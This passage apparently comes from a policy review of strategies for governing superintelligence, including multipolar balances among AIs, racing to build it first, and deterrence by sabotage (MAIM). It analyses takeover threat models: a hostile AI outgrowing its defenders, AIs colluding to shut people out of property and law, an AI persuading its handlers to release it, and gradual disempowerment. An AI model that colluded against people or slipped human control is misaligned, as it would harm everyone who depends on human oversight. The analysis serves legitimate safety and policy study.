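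High rates of compliance can also mislead, because they may mean that a treaty changed very little. Governments usually sign treaties they expect to keep, and negotiators may weaken a treaty to attract more members. The historical record also cannot include any failure that killed everyone, because nobody would be alive to study it.

A fairer method is to choose cases with similar incentives before considering how they turned out. The agreement to conserve Atlantic tuna rarely comes up in debates about AI, but it has a weakness that a joint project would share. As members let the fish recover, outsiders gain more by catching them. Members have imposed trade restrictions, but the agreement had only about 35 members when Barrett wrote, so outsiders could sell their catch elsewhere. A joint project that stopped most of its competitors would likewise increase the reward for anyone who broke away.

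Rules on oil tankers are a more hopeful example. For decades governments tried to limit how much oil ships discharged at sea when they flushed their tanks, but nobody could watch every ship. In the 1970s they began to require separate tanks for ballast water instead, which inspectors could easily check for, and ports could turn away ships without them. By November 2003 the treaty requiring these tanks had 127 members, which accounted for almost 97% of the world's shipping tonnage, and Barrett reports perfect compliance with the equipment rule. The equivalent for AI would be to regulate chips and large data centres, which inspectors can count, instead of relying on promises about how developers use them. Such rules would become less effective, though, if developers eventually needed far fewer chips to build something dangerous.

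## Many AIs that keep one another in check

Some people who doubt that the world will ever build superintelligence together also think a single project would be dangerous, even if every government joined. They think people would be safer with many AIs, none strong enough to overpower the rest. Countries and companies could then keep their own programmes without negotiating a charter for a shared one. Supporters of this view disagree about what would restrain each AI.

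### Shared improvements

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated whether a single AI could suddenly outgrow all the others. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* and other posts, Yudkowsky argued that an AI's improvements could speed up its work on further improvements. Earlier inventors had never sustained this cycle. Douglas Engelbart, a pioneer of interactive computing, built tools that helped his own engineering, but not enough for him to produce a second round of equally useful tools. As Hanson understood the argument, one AI might go from weak and unnoticed to ruling the world within a few weeks.

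Hanson argued in his replies to Yudkowsky that AIs improve mainly by gathering content (the many small pieces of knowledge and skill inside a system) and much less through better architecture (its overall design). Developers that follow common standards can trade content, so the whole industry might grow very quickly, but one project would struggle to get far ahead. Even 20 deep insights, each making an AI twice as effective, would multiply its power by only about a million, which Hanson thought nowhere near enough for a takeover. Yudkowsky doubted that AIs with different designs could trade much content. He argued that two AIs that had each learned what an apple is would store the idea in different "languages", and that relearning it from examples would be easier than translating it.

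Hanson's predictions have had mixed results since then. He called it "pure fantasy" that raw data and the right architecture would be enough for human-level intelligence. Large language models have come closer to that than he expected, although their data consist largely of human writing, the kind of inherited content he thought AIs would need. He was more clearly right about sharing. Developers copy published methods and train models on one another's outputs, which avoids the translation problem, and Chinese models have trailed American ones by only about seven months on average. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* records that in 2019 he still expected intelligence to come from many tools that are not fully general.

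Hanson also suggested ways to limit the harm. Developers afraid of losing could buy shares in rival projects. He also proposed that developers, like pit bull owners, should have to show that they could pay for any damage, perhaps with insurance. Insurers would then insist on tests and slower development. Insurance could work for ordinary accidents, but nobody could collect on a policy after a catastrophe that killed everyone, so insurers have little reason to charge for that risk.

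### Open development

Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, propose spreading AI deliberately by developing it in public. They distrust any elite group that claims to know what is best for everyone. They also argue that someone could corrupt a secret project's leaders, seize the project by force or defect with its results, whereas outsiders can find the flaws in open code. They present their case for openness as a judgement and admit that nobody can weigh it rigorously against the danger of misuse.

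They expected bans to fail, partly because governments will not give up ordinary AI and experts cannot clearly separate it from early AGI. A ban that some countries broke might also leave the work to the people least concerned with ethics.

Goertzel and Pitt rely partly for safety on a community of AIs with roughly similar ethics, which would correct any member that went astray. The AIs would do this better if they could read much of one another's minds, which favors designs that store knowledge explicitly, unlike the large neural networks that now dominate AI. Goertzel and Pitt concede that the community would offer no protection if one member suddenly became much more intelligent while its ethics changed. They hope that a single member of a large, uniform network would find it hard to seize the resources the others needed to respond.

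### Rivals that report one another

David Brin, a physicist and science-fiction writer, would rely on rivalry more than on shared ethics. Brin (2023), in *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?*, rejects three common pictures of future AI: a corporate slave, a blob that spreads everywhere and a single all-powerful machine. His fuller account in WIRED, *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, likens these to feudalism, chaos and despotism. He prefers separate AIs of roughly equal strength, each with an identity that others can check. He argues that soon only AIs will be quick enough to catch other AIs cheating, so people should offer them extra memory or computing power as a reward for catching cheaters.

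The identity system would work like this:

1. Each AI above a certain level keeps a "soul kernel", an identifying core, in one particular piece of hardware, though it may do most of its work elsewhere.
2. Customers and rival AIs query that hardware to confirm which AI they are dealing with.
3. They refuse to do business with any AI that fails the check.
4. A stronger AI vouches for each AI too weak to need a kernel of its own.
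5. An AI that loses its kernel, for example through a court case, must find another trusted host or become an outlaw.

Brin hopes that such a boycott would spread faster than any law. But a boycott can hurt only an AI that needs customers, and one that had stolen enough computing power might not need them. Registration would also not make the AIs equally strong, which Brin's plan requires.

In January 2026, writing for Imagining the Digital Future, Brin again called such competition the only method that had ever tamed human predators. His examples include lawyers and businesses, which compete under rules that courts and governments enforce. He seems to have moved some way towards supporting such rules for AI. In 2023 he doubted that regulation could work by itself, but by March 2026, according to Techstrong TV's *The 50-Year Mistake* (2026), he wanted mandatory digital licences for every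 AI agent, as well as "white hat" AIs to fight the bad ones.

### Bounded services instead of agents

Eric Drexler would avoid building a powerful general agent. His report *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each do a limited job, such as translating a text, designing a molecule or improving another service. Together they could do whatever a superintelligence could. Each would complete its task with the time and resources allotted and have no plans beyond that. People would decide which services to combine and could use some to check the work of others.

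The main worry is that the services would not stay bounded. Turchin and colleagues warn that they could turn into agents, or create them, because agents would be more efficient. Customers seem to prefer agents. Someone who can hand over a whole project doesn't want to divide it into tasks and supervise each one, and companies now compete to sell AI that works alone for long periods. Developers could still build those agents from limited parts and put separate checks between them, but the rest of the world would be safe only if every capable developer did so.

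### Making defence easier

In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed speeding up the development of technologies that help defenders more than attackers, an approach he called d/acc. Examples include vaccines, cleaner indoor air and software that its makers can prove secure. Much of this needs no treaty, because a country that secures its power grid protects itself whatever others do. However, Buterin did not expect a balance among AIs to last without effort, because trying to keep Ethereum decentralised had made him worry that such balances are unstable.

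*Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, by Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, focuses on computer security. It proposes rebuilding software so that each program has only the permissions its job requires, which would leave an attacker who captured one program able to do little with it. Researchers have known most of the techniques since the 1960s and 1970s. The best example is seL4, a small operating-system core with a mathematical proof of its security, which survived a simulated attack that no other software had withstood. Such a proof holds however intelligent the attacker is, provided the hardware matches its design. It cannot stop an AI from persuading its handlers to release it, though Peterson and colleagues think it implausible that handlers would be so gullible.

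Cost is the bigger obstacle. Peterson and colleagues think most companies would reject protection that cost even 3% more, and that fully trustworthy hardware would cost at least ten times as much for the same performance. They therefore propose building secure systems alongside the old ones, as personal computers developed alongside mainframes and later displaced them. Blockchains are promising because thieves quickly destroy the insecure ones. Ethereum was built to run without a central authority, yet when hackers took $60 million from the DAO, an early investment program on it, the community collectively decided to create a new version of the system in which the theft had never happened.

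Peterson and colleagues agree with Bostrom that one AI is more likely to leap ahead than to advance gradually with the others. They argue that anyone able to control the first such AI should use that control to spread the technology among many parties, with checks and balances like those in the American constitution. But the leader would then have to give away its lead just when the lead is most valuable, and nobody else could force it to do so.

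### How long a balance might last

The distributed proposals depend, to different degrees, on AIs' capabilities staying close, defence keeping up with attack, and AIs not combining against people. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a hostile AI has 10% of the world's AI capability, and the AIs with the other 90% all work against it. To match them, it must grow ninefold relative to them, or about 3.2 doublings. If its capability doubles every three months and theirs every four, it gains one doubling on them a year and draws level after about 38 months. If its capability doubles every two months instead, it gains three doublings a year and draws level after about 13 months.

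In the next table, one assumption changes at a time. The defenders always double every four months, and any AIs that join the hostile one grow as fast as it does.

| Starting position | Months to a match if the hostile side doubles every 3 months | Every 2 months |
|---|---|---|
| It has 1% of total capability | 80 | 27 |
| It has 10% | 38 | 13 |
| It has 10%, and AIs with another 20% join it | 15 | 5 |
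| It has 10%, and attack is easy, so it needs only a third of the defenders' capability | 19 | 6 |
| It has 10%, and defence is easy, so it needs three times their capability | 57 | 19 |

If the defenders copied every improvement and grew equally fast, the hostile AI would never catch up. This is the strongest argument for Hanson's sharing and for open development, but a hostile AI would have a strong reason to keep its improvements secret. The defenders would also have to notice it, agree that it was dangerous and act together before it caught up.

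Faster progress also upsets the balance between developers, even if the follower stays the same number of months behind. A follower seven months behind has about 30% of the leader's capability if capability doubles every four months, but only about 9% if it doubles every two.

Total capability may also be the wrong measure of whether other AIs could stop a dangerous one. Turchin and colleagues point out that such an AI could act locally and quickly, for instance by making a biological virus, and kill everyone before stronger AIs could respond. They hope that many AIs watching one another could prevent or contain such an attack, which would require very thorough surveillance.

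### Dangerous abilities in many hands

The more widely AI spreads, the more people can misuse it. Suppose that 100 groups a year try to start an engineered pandemic and that defences have a 99% chance of stopping each attempt. There is then a 63% chance that at least one attempt succeeds in a given year. Lowering that to about 10% would require defences with a 99.9% chance of stopping each attempt.

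Goertzel and Pitt were somewhat reassured that terrorists had made little use of dangerous knowledge that was already public. They thought this was because people who join such groups seldom have the skill to turn published science into working technology. This explanation was reasonable in 2012, but a capable AI could supply the missing skill.

Buterin's approach is the best reply. Clean air and good vaccines protect people from any attacker, so nobody has to identify the attackers first. Defenders of open development can add that a monopoly exposes everyone to the errors and ambitions of one group. Both replies depend on people installing the defences in time, which Peterson and colleagues are pessimistic about. They expect that after a disastrous cyberattack, frightened governments and companies would spend more on familiar methods that do not work, because the better ones would look experimental.

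### Collusion and conflict

Yudkowsky found a weak point in Hanson's argument. Even if no AI outruns the others, all of them together may outrun people. If the AIs do not care about people, they would gain by shutting these slow, defenceless property owners out of the legal system and dividing up what they own. Hanson answered that AIs would need property rights and other institutions to keep the peace among themselves, and that robbing people would put those institutions at risk. Yudkowsky thought AIs would manage without that protection, since they could watch all their investments at once and read their advisers' source code.

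*Biological humans and the rising tide of AI* questions whether AIs that keep one another in check would protect humans, because farming civilisations displaced nomadic ones by force without having to abandon property rights among themselves. The paper also argues that keeping people alive will become a less and less profitable use of resources.

There is some evidence that machines can collude without planning to. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano and colleagues let simple pricing programs compete in a simulated market. The programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating. When one undercut the other, both cut prices for a while and then gradually raised them again. Overthrowing humanity would be far harder than fixing prices, but the experiment shows that machines with separate owners and opposed interests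 won't necessarily compete.

Openness between AIs could make the problem worse. Goertzel and Pitt want AIs to read one another's minds so they can correct a dangerous one. Hanson expected AIs to reveal their inner workings to prove they would keep their promises. AIs with that ability could also trust one another in a plot against people.

Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that present law traps people and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best to destroy or permanently disempower the other. They would let AIs make contracts, own property and go to court, as companies can, so that both sides could profit from trade and AIs would have a reason to keep the peace. This strengthens Hanson's case, because an AI that owned property would lose something if property law collapsed. But an AI would want to trade with people only while they had something it wanted, and if AIs could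 own property, they might eventually own most of it.

AIs that do not collude may fight instead. Turchin and colleagues want them to have diverse goals, so that at least some would favour people, but this gives the AIs more to fight about. Goertzel and Pitt want them to have similar ethics, which makes them more likely to share the same dangerous flaw. Hanson thought fear of loss would restrain the AIs, because war destroys the resources they want. Turchin and colleagues add that AIs could expand into space in different directions. Neither argument offers much reassurance to people on Earth, where the AIs would start, especially if bargaining fails.

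### Losing control without a takeover

People could lose control even if no AI rebelled and the balance of power among AIs held. The AI researcher Andrew Critch describes how in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In his story, companies begin to use AI for management because competitors that do so make faster and better deals. The automated companies then trade mostly with each other and form a "production web" that needs no human workers. People enjoy cheap goods, so courts find no harm to punish. Countries that regulate strictly lose business to those that do not. By the time everyone sees that the companies no longer serve human interests, people depend on them too heavily to shut them down. The companies gradually use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need.

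Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks that automate and keep up. Both versions end the same way because competitive pressure causes the outcome, largely regardless of which company or machine takes each step. If one were stopped, another would take its place.

Critch's outcome seems to require AIs that are already misaligned, because an AI that faithfully served its shareholders would warn them, and would spend money on their food and air as readily as on new factories. But a small misalignment may be enough if competition keeps adding to it. A board might tell its AI to stop asking for approval because delays lose the company business, while wishing that other boards wouldn't do the same. If each of 10,000 such compromises preserved 99.99% of the AI's remaining regard for human interests, only 37% would be left.

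*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) extends the argument beyond companies. Governments serve their citizens partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and AI could replace people in all three roles. A state that no longer needed its citizens would have less reason to listen to them, and they would have less power to make it listen. If people lost influence in one area, they could also lose it faster in another, for example if automated companies used their wealth to shape the law.

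Peterson and colleagues foresaw part of this problem. They expect human skills to become nearly worthless after AGI while capital earns enormous returns, so they would give everyone some capital. On "Inheritance Day", which Drexler proposed, each living person would receive an equal share of the unclaimed resources of space, mostly in a trust that pays out gradually. This would give people an income without taking anyone's property, but they would still depend on someone to enforce their claims.

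Spreading power more widely does not help against this kind of failure, and may make it happen sooner by adding competitors. Critch would instead reduce the pressure to compete, which requires companies and countries to act together.

### What people would still have to agree on

Distributed AI avoids two of the hardest problems of a joint project. No country has to trust a host to share a superintelligence, and nobody has to choose one set of values for it. But nearly every version still needs a shared rule or institution.

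| Proposal | What it needs in common | Who must adopt it |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson | Property rights, liability and insurance | Courts and regulators wherever developers work |
| Goertzel and Pitt | Similar ethics and minds that other AIs can read | Designers of most powerful AIs |
| Brin | Registration, and a boycott of unregistered AIs | Most businesses, and governments if licences are mandatory |
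| Drexler | Limits that keep services from becoming agents | Every capable developer |
| Buterin | Better defences | Each country for itself, with more benefit if others join |
| Peterson and colleagues | Secure software, later a shared defence system | Most of the software industry, then the major powers |

These rules are mostly easier to agree on than a joint project, because a few countries could require insurance or secure software and benefit immediately. By contrast, a ban on rival projects gives little protection until nearly every capable country obeys it. Defence is the most attractive place to start, since those who pay for it get much of the benefit.

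If the AIs are superintelligent, someone must still detect one that is secretly pulling ahead, which is close to the verification problem of a joint project. Someone must also have the authority and strength to stop it. Turchin and colleagues accept this, and call their network of AIs a "Multipolar Singleton" because constant negotiation would make it act as one power. If MIRI is right that nobody can align a superintelligence, having many of them might protect the AIs from one another but leave people unprotected.

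Peterson and colleagues face the same difficulty with future weapons based on nanotechnology. They would defend against these with a network of automated systems that watch one another and together hold "an effective monopoly of force". All sides would have to switch the network on at the same time, because a country that finished first might attack before the others were ready. Fear of this could lead any of them to strike early, and Peterson and colleagues see no simple answer to the problem.

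In January 2025 Buterin also suggested a global control, as a fallback if liability rules proved too weak. It could cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment. Industrial AI hardware would stop working unless several international bodies approved its continued use each week. Governments would have to agree on who controlled this switch and make sure that no large stock of chips lacked it, so the United States and China would both have to consent, as they would to a moratorium.

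## A national lead, and deterrence by threat of sabotage

A government that expects neither a joint project nor a lasting balance among many AIs can try to build superintelligence before its rivals do, or threaten to sabotage any rival's attempt. Both strategies assume that the United States and China will keep competing.

### The plan to win first

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who expects any treaty against superintelligence to collapse, wants a coalition of democracies led by the United States to build it first. With a clear lead, the coalition could slow down at the most dangerous stage and put more work into alignment. He calls this the ability to "cash in" parts of the lead (quoted in Rendall et al.). The coalition would then offer other countries a share of the benefits if they accepted its safety rules.

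The top recommendation of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's 2024 report was a government-run programme, like the Manhattan Project, to compete in the AI race, according to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security*.

Current American policy shares the aim of winning but little else with either plan. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, quoted by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, calls it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win the race. But the leading programmes still belong to private companies, and the government has wavered over how hard to hold China back. It allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips there under certain conditions, then tightened restrictions on advanced chips in November 2026. Rendall and colleagues find that the administration has shown little concern about whether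 superintelligence would be aligned, although its talks with China have touched on testing.

Trying to build superintelligence first is a good strategy only if the coalition has a real lead, can keep its work secret and secure, will use its lead to work on safety, and can finish before a rival attacks.

### How much safety a lead can buy

America's lead over China in AI has averaged about seven months, so a coalition that paused for six months to work on alignment would have about one month of its lead left. Even that month would be uncertain, because the gap varies and a rival may hide its best work.

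Aschenbrenner wants the coalition to use its lead both to make its AI safe and to impose its terms, but slowing down for safety shrinks the lead. If dominating China required a six-month lead, a coalition seven months ahead could spend only one month on extra caution.

Supporters of racing reply that faster development also helps safety research, because researchers need powerful models to study and can use them as assistants. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this may be true, but point out that a race leaves less time to use each model. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to work with each generation before a more dangerous one replaces it. Many safety methods also depend on someone being willing to stop, since a test that reveals a dangerous ability helps little if the developer releases the model anyway.

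A government in a close race may not want to stop. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warn in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were to fall behind a rival. A government with a lead has time to be cautious, but its fear of falling behind gives it a reason not to use that time.

### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman accept two assumptions behind the plan: that superintelligence would let its first builder overpower even nuclear-armed states, and that governments understand this and care above all about their own survival. But they argue that if both are true, racing is extremely dangerous.

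China could keep up with a US project by stealing its work, in which case the United States would have paid for both programmes. If China couldn't steal the work, it might attack the project instead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies generally reach level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale of cybersecurity, where only level 5 would stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. Stricter measures, such as cutting the laboratory off from outside networks and watching its staff closely, would drive away some of the best researchers and concentrate the project in fewer places, making it easier to destroy.

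Katzke and Futerman see three ways in which the United States might avoid this dilemma, each with its own problem:

- China might not realise what superintelligence could do. But then it would have no reason to race, and the United States would have no need to hurry.
- The United States might hide its progress. But a project of this size needs data centres, electricity, chips and well-known scientists, all of which foreign spies can watch.
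- China might expect to win and so see no need to attack. But the race would then have to be very close, which would leave the United States no lead to spend on safety.

Success would bring further dangers. To overpower every army and every other advanced AI, a superintelligence would probably have to improve very quickly, leaving its makers little time to learn how to control it. If they did control it, the few people in charge would have the same advantage over their own country as over its enemies. Aschenbrenner fears that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent, but a US monopoly on it could also produce a dictator in the United States.

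A rational government might still go ahead. In an example from *The Manhattan Trap*, the United States thinks it has a 90% chance of controlling a superintelligence. If it holds back, it expects a 20% chance that China will build one, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as a superintelligence that nobody controls. Building therefore carries a 10% risk of disaster, compared with 20% for holding back, so it builds. But the example leaves out war. If building also carried a separate 12% risk of a ruinous war, the chance of avoiding both disasters would be 0.90 × 0.88, or about 79%, slightly below the 80% chance of avoiding disaster by holding back.

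The argument works only against someone who accepts its assumptions. A government that wants a richer economy and better weapons can seek a general lead in AI without trying to overpower its rivals. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge this, and it may describe much of current American policy. But the government could fall into the trap without choosing to, because most leading companies plan to let AI design its own successors.

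Katzke and Futerman are also optimistic about the alternative. Research on arms control suggests that inspection works best when a weapon is easy to tell apart from civilian technology and is not yet part of a country's economy. Otherwise, inspectors must see so much that they learn military secrets. Katzke and Futerman think that a superintelligence project would meet both conditions, and that shared fear of a race might be enough to enforce a ban. Inspection would work best if the project needs a very large data centre. If developers can use ordinary data centres, inspectors will have to look inside facilities that also serve businesses and armies.

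### Would a rival strike first?

Katzke and Futerman expect a rival to consider a limited attack on data centres and chip factories, perhaps with cyberweapons or conventional missiles. The rival would be betting that the United States would not start a nuclear war over them. They cite a war game about AI races in which the countries that fell behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. This is weak evidence of what governments would do, because a war game reflects what its players found plausible.

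Rendall and colleagues are more doubtful, because leaders have no experience of superintelligence and may dismiss it as science fiction. Leaders would also be slow to attack a nuclear power over research that looked harmless. This view has some historical support, since the United States never carried out the early strike on the Soviet Union that several of its generals favoured in the 1940s.

Leaders might behave differently if they could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. In 1962 the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and President Kennedy put the chance of it between one in three and even. A race would also make any crisis over Taiwan and its chip factories more dangerous.

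Chinese complacency does little to support the argument that the United States should build superintelligence first. If Chinese leaders think superintelligence is science fiction, they are unlikely to attack the American project, but they are also unlikely to race against it. They might also change their minds late, when the project is nearly finished and an attack seems most urgent.

### Is China racing for superintelligence?

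The case for winning first depends heavily on China's intentions. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear intent on racing to superintelligence, at least in public. They cite AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found that people associated with the United States had created and promoted almost all of the narrative that China is in such a race. Some of them believe it, but technology companies also have a commercial interest in it because it helps them argue against regulation.

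In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum looked for signs that any country was in an all-out race and found relatively little government investment in the most advanced systems. Researchers still moved between laboratories and countries, and companies released many leading models for anyone to download. A government that expected those models to decide the balance of power would probably have stopped the releases.

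More recent evidence shows that Chinese companies are competing hard in AI. They have stayed close to the American frontier, partly by using smuggled chips. But a company that only wanted to sell better software would also need those chips and try to catch up. China's chips are also spread among dozens of developers, whereas a government trying to win an AI race with a limited supply would have good reason to concentrate them.

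None of this rules out a secret programme, and Xi could change China's policy with a single decision. Rendall and colleagues cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. Their conclusion is a reasonable reading of public behaviour, but it is not established.

Because it is uncertain whether China is racing, the United States has more reason to watch China closely than to race it. It may start a race if it wrongly assumes that China is already racing, whereas if it wrongly assumes the opposite, it probably has some months to notice and respond, provided that it really is ahead and has good intelligence on China.

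### How deterrence by sabotage would work

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reject both a joint project in the near future and a Manhattan Project for AI. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI. They expect rivals to respond to an American bid for dominance with sabotage, and they propose a system of deterrence based on that threat, called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM).

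Under MAIM, each state threatens to disable any project that could give a rival control of the world. A state would begin with spying and move on to covert sabotage, then open cyberattacks. The last resort would be military strikes on data centres. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* adds the energy infrastructure they depend on as a target. The clearest trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AIs develop their successors without human researchers.

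If MAIM worked, each state would expect its rival to sabotage any attempt to build superintelligence, so neither would gain much by trying. This seems to avoid the commitment problem, because a state doesn't need to trust a rival's promise if it can stop the rival from breaking it.

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend ways to keep the threats from causing a war. States should explain in advance how they would escalate, and build large data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. They should also avoid fortifying their projects so heavily that only a major attack could stop them. Eventually they should let one another inspect their projects.

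### Comparison with nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers can each destroy the other even after suffering a surprise attack. The two kinds of deterrence differ in their most important conditions.

| Condition | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Clear red lines | A nuclear attack is unmistakable | AI takes over research by degrees |
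| Visible violations | Satellites and other sensors can detect launches and explosions | The forbidden work happens inside computers |
| Reliable means | Some weapons would survive a first strike | Data centres are vulnerable now, but may not remain so |
| Controlled escalation | Each side can avoid war by not attacking | One side may have to attack to keep the system working |

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) objects to judging MAIM by nuclear standards. Nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens to stop a project before it succeeds, so it needs no retaliation and works even if nobody can identify the saboteur. The paper compares MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. But China and the United States, unlike Iran, could respond with nuclear weapons. Anonymous sabotage could also lead the victim to retaliate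 against the wrong country.

### Red lines and false alarms

Several critics argue that MAIM has no usable red lines. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence recursion is one, and that a threat can be effective without being precise. For example, American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on the country's infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. No enemy has taken down the power grid, even though the generals have not said how destructive an attack would have to be.

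Everyone notices a blackout, though, and the attacker knows that it is attacking. A laboratory may not realize that it is drifting towards recursion if it gives its AIs only a little more freedom each month. At some companies, AI already does much of the research while people choose the goals and check the results. One government might call this ordinary automation, while its rival might think the line had been crossed.

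States may also have too little time to react. Hendrycks and Khoja report that David Abecassis, writing for himself in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), worries that a recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks. They reply that in most projections this would take months or years, and that states could agree on earlier red lines if necessary. Earlier red lines would leave more time, but they would be harder to agree on because they would prohibit more useful research.

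Iskander Rehman and two RAND colleagues warn that poor intelligence could lead to attacks on innocent projects. Jason Ross Arnold, another critic, adds that a sudden advance could take a rival by surprise. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a country starts a forbidden project in a given year, and that its rival's spies detect 90% of such projects but also raise a false alarm in 10% of the years without one. Only about a third of their alarms would be real, so a government that attacked after every alarm would usually attack a country that had kept within the limits.

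Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence carries this risk, with or without MAIM, and that inspections and agreed steps would reduce it. The reply is fair if governments would resort to sabotage anyway. But if they would otherwise do nothing, as Rendall and colleagues think possible, MAIM could add to the danger by encouraging them to treat AI research as a threat to their survival.

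### Would the threat deter anyone?

Hendrycks and Khoja think sabotage would work today. The most advanced projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings too large and hot to hide easily underground. Most laboratories have poor security, and a powerful state could interrupt the supply of the best chips for months or years.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that this will last. Companies could use their own AIs to find and fix weaknesses. Even in wars between countries with advanced cyber forces, few cyberattacks have severely damaged a chosen target. If covert methods stopped working, only the threat of missiles would be left. MAIM calls for states to leave their projects open to sabotage, but companies have to protect their models from criminals and terrorists, and the same protection would keep out a rival government.

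Even successful sabotage may be too mild to deter a state from pursuing superintelligence. Rehman and colleagues point out that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having it sabotaged, so it may see little harm in trying. Abecassis makes a similar objection.

Suppose, for illustration, that superintelligence is worth 100 to a state and the project costs 10, whether or not it succeeds. If sabotage merely ends the project, trying is worthwhile unless the chance of sabotage is above 90%. If the attack also does 100 worth of damage elsewhere, any chance above 45% is enough to deter the state. A nuclear war that did 10,000 worth of damage would deter an attack worth 100 even if the chance of retaliation were only about 1%. Nuclear deterrence can therefore work when retaliation is unlikely, but MAIM needs sabotage to be nearly certain or the punishment to be much harsher,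 and harsher punishment makes war more likely.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful without stopping every project. A determined rival would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow its research. If protection raised the cost in the example from 10 to 40, a 60% chance of sabotage would be enough to deter the rival. But good protection would also make sabotage less likely to succeed. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a state that fortified its project and refused to negotiate would reveal its intentions, and others could then justify stronger action.

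The critics also disagree with Hendrycks and Khoja about whether governments would care enough to carry out the threat. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, is sceptical, and Hendrycks and Khoja report that both writers doubt governments have the foresight to act in time. They also doubt that one country could gain a decisive lead, since China is only months behind. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies already routinely spy on rivals' technology and prepare attacks on it, and that a recursion could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one.

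Routine preparation doesn't make a threat credible, though. A president who ordered an attack on Chinese data centres would risk war to prevent something many voters had never heard of. Rehman and colleagues call such threats "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja consider them self-defence, because they see a bid for total dominance as the real aggression. They also expect public opinion to change as the danger becomes clearer. They may be right, but MAIM would be weak until then.

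MAIM could slow AI development, giving researchers more time to work on alignment. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that states might train their best AIs to watch and obstruct an enemy, which would reward the power-seeking that makes AI dangerous. They can't tell whether deterrence or an open race is more likely to lead to nuclear war.

### What rivals would still have to agree on

A state that wins the race still needs some agreement from the states that lose. Before the coalition finishes building superintelligence, China must believe that it can survive an American victory; otherwise it has a reason to attack. Afterwards, China must accept the coalition's offer of a share, although the coalition could later take it back. The same commitment problem makes a joint project hard to start, but it is worse for China here because China would have no part in running the laboratory. If China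 refused the offer, the coalition would have to intimidate or disarm it, and Rendall and colleagues doubt that the consequences would be acceptable.

MAIM requires less agreement at first. States can spy on and threaten one another without a treaty, and would only need to understand what the threats meant. But, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe, MAIM only works if governments already believe in it. If a government didn't know that its rival feared automated research, it could provoke an attack without realizing it. The new incident channel between Washington and Beijing could carry warnings, but its published terms do not cover forbidden experiments.

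Deterrence would also need more cooperation over time. Once developers can train dangerous models on scattered or ordinary computers, disabling a few large data centres will no longer stop them. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this and hope that MAIM will hold for some years, until states can verify one another's work. They argue that threats would help bring about an agreement on verification, since countries that can already disrupt each other have a reason to prefer inspections.

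Hendrycks and colleagues envisage a final stage in which states negotiate the supervised development of more powerful AI. Each state could keep its own programme, so they would not need to choose a host for a shared laboratory. They would still have to agree on what to inspect, when development was safe enough to continue and who could stop it. MAIM would postpone those negotiations and give the United States and China some leverage in them, but the two countries would have to hold them eventually.
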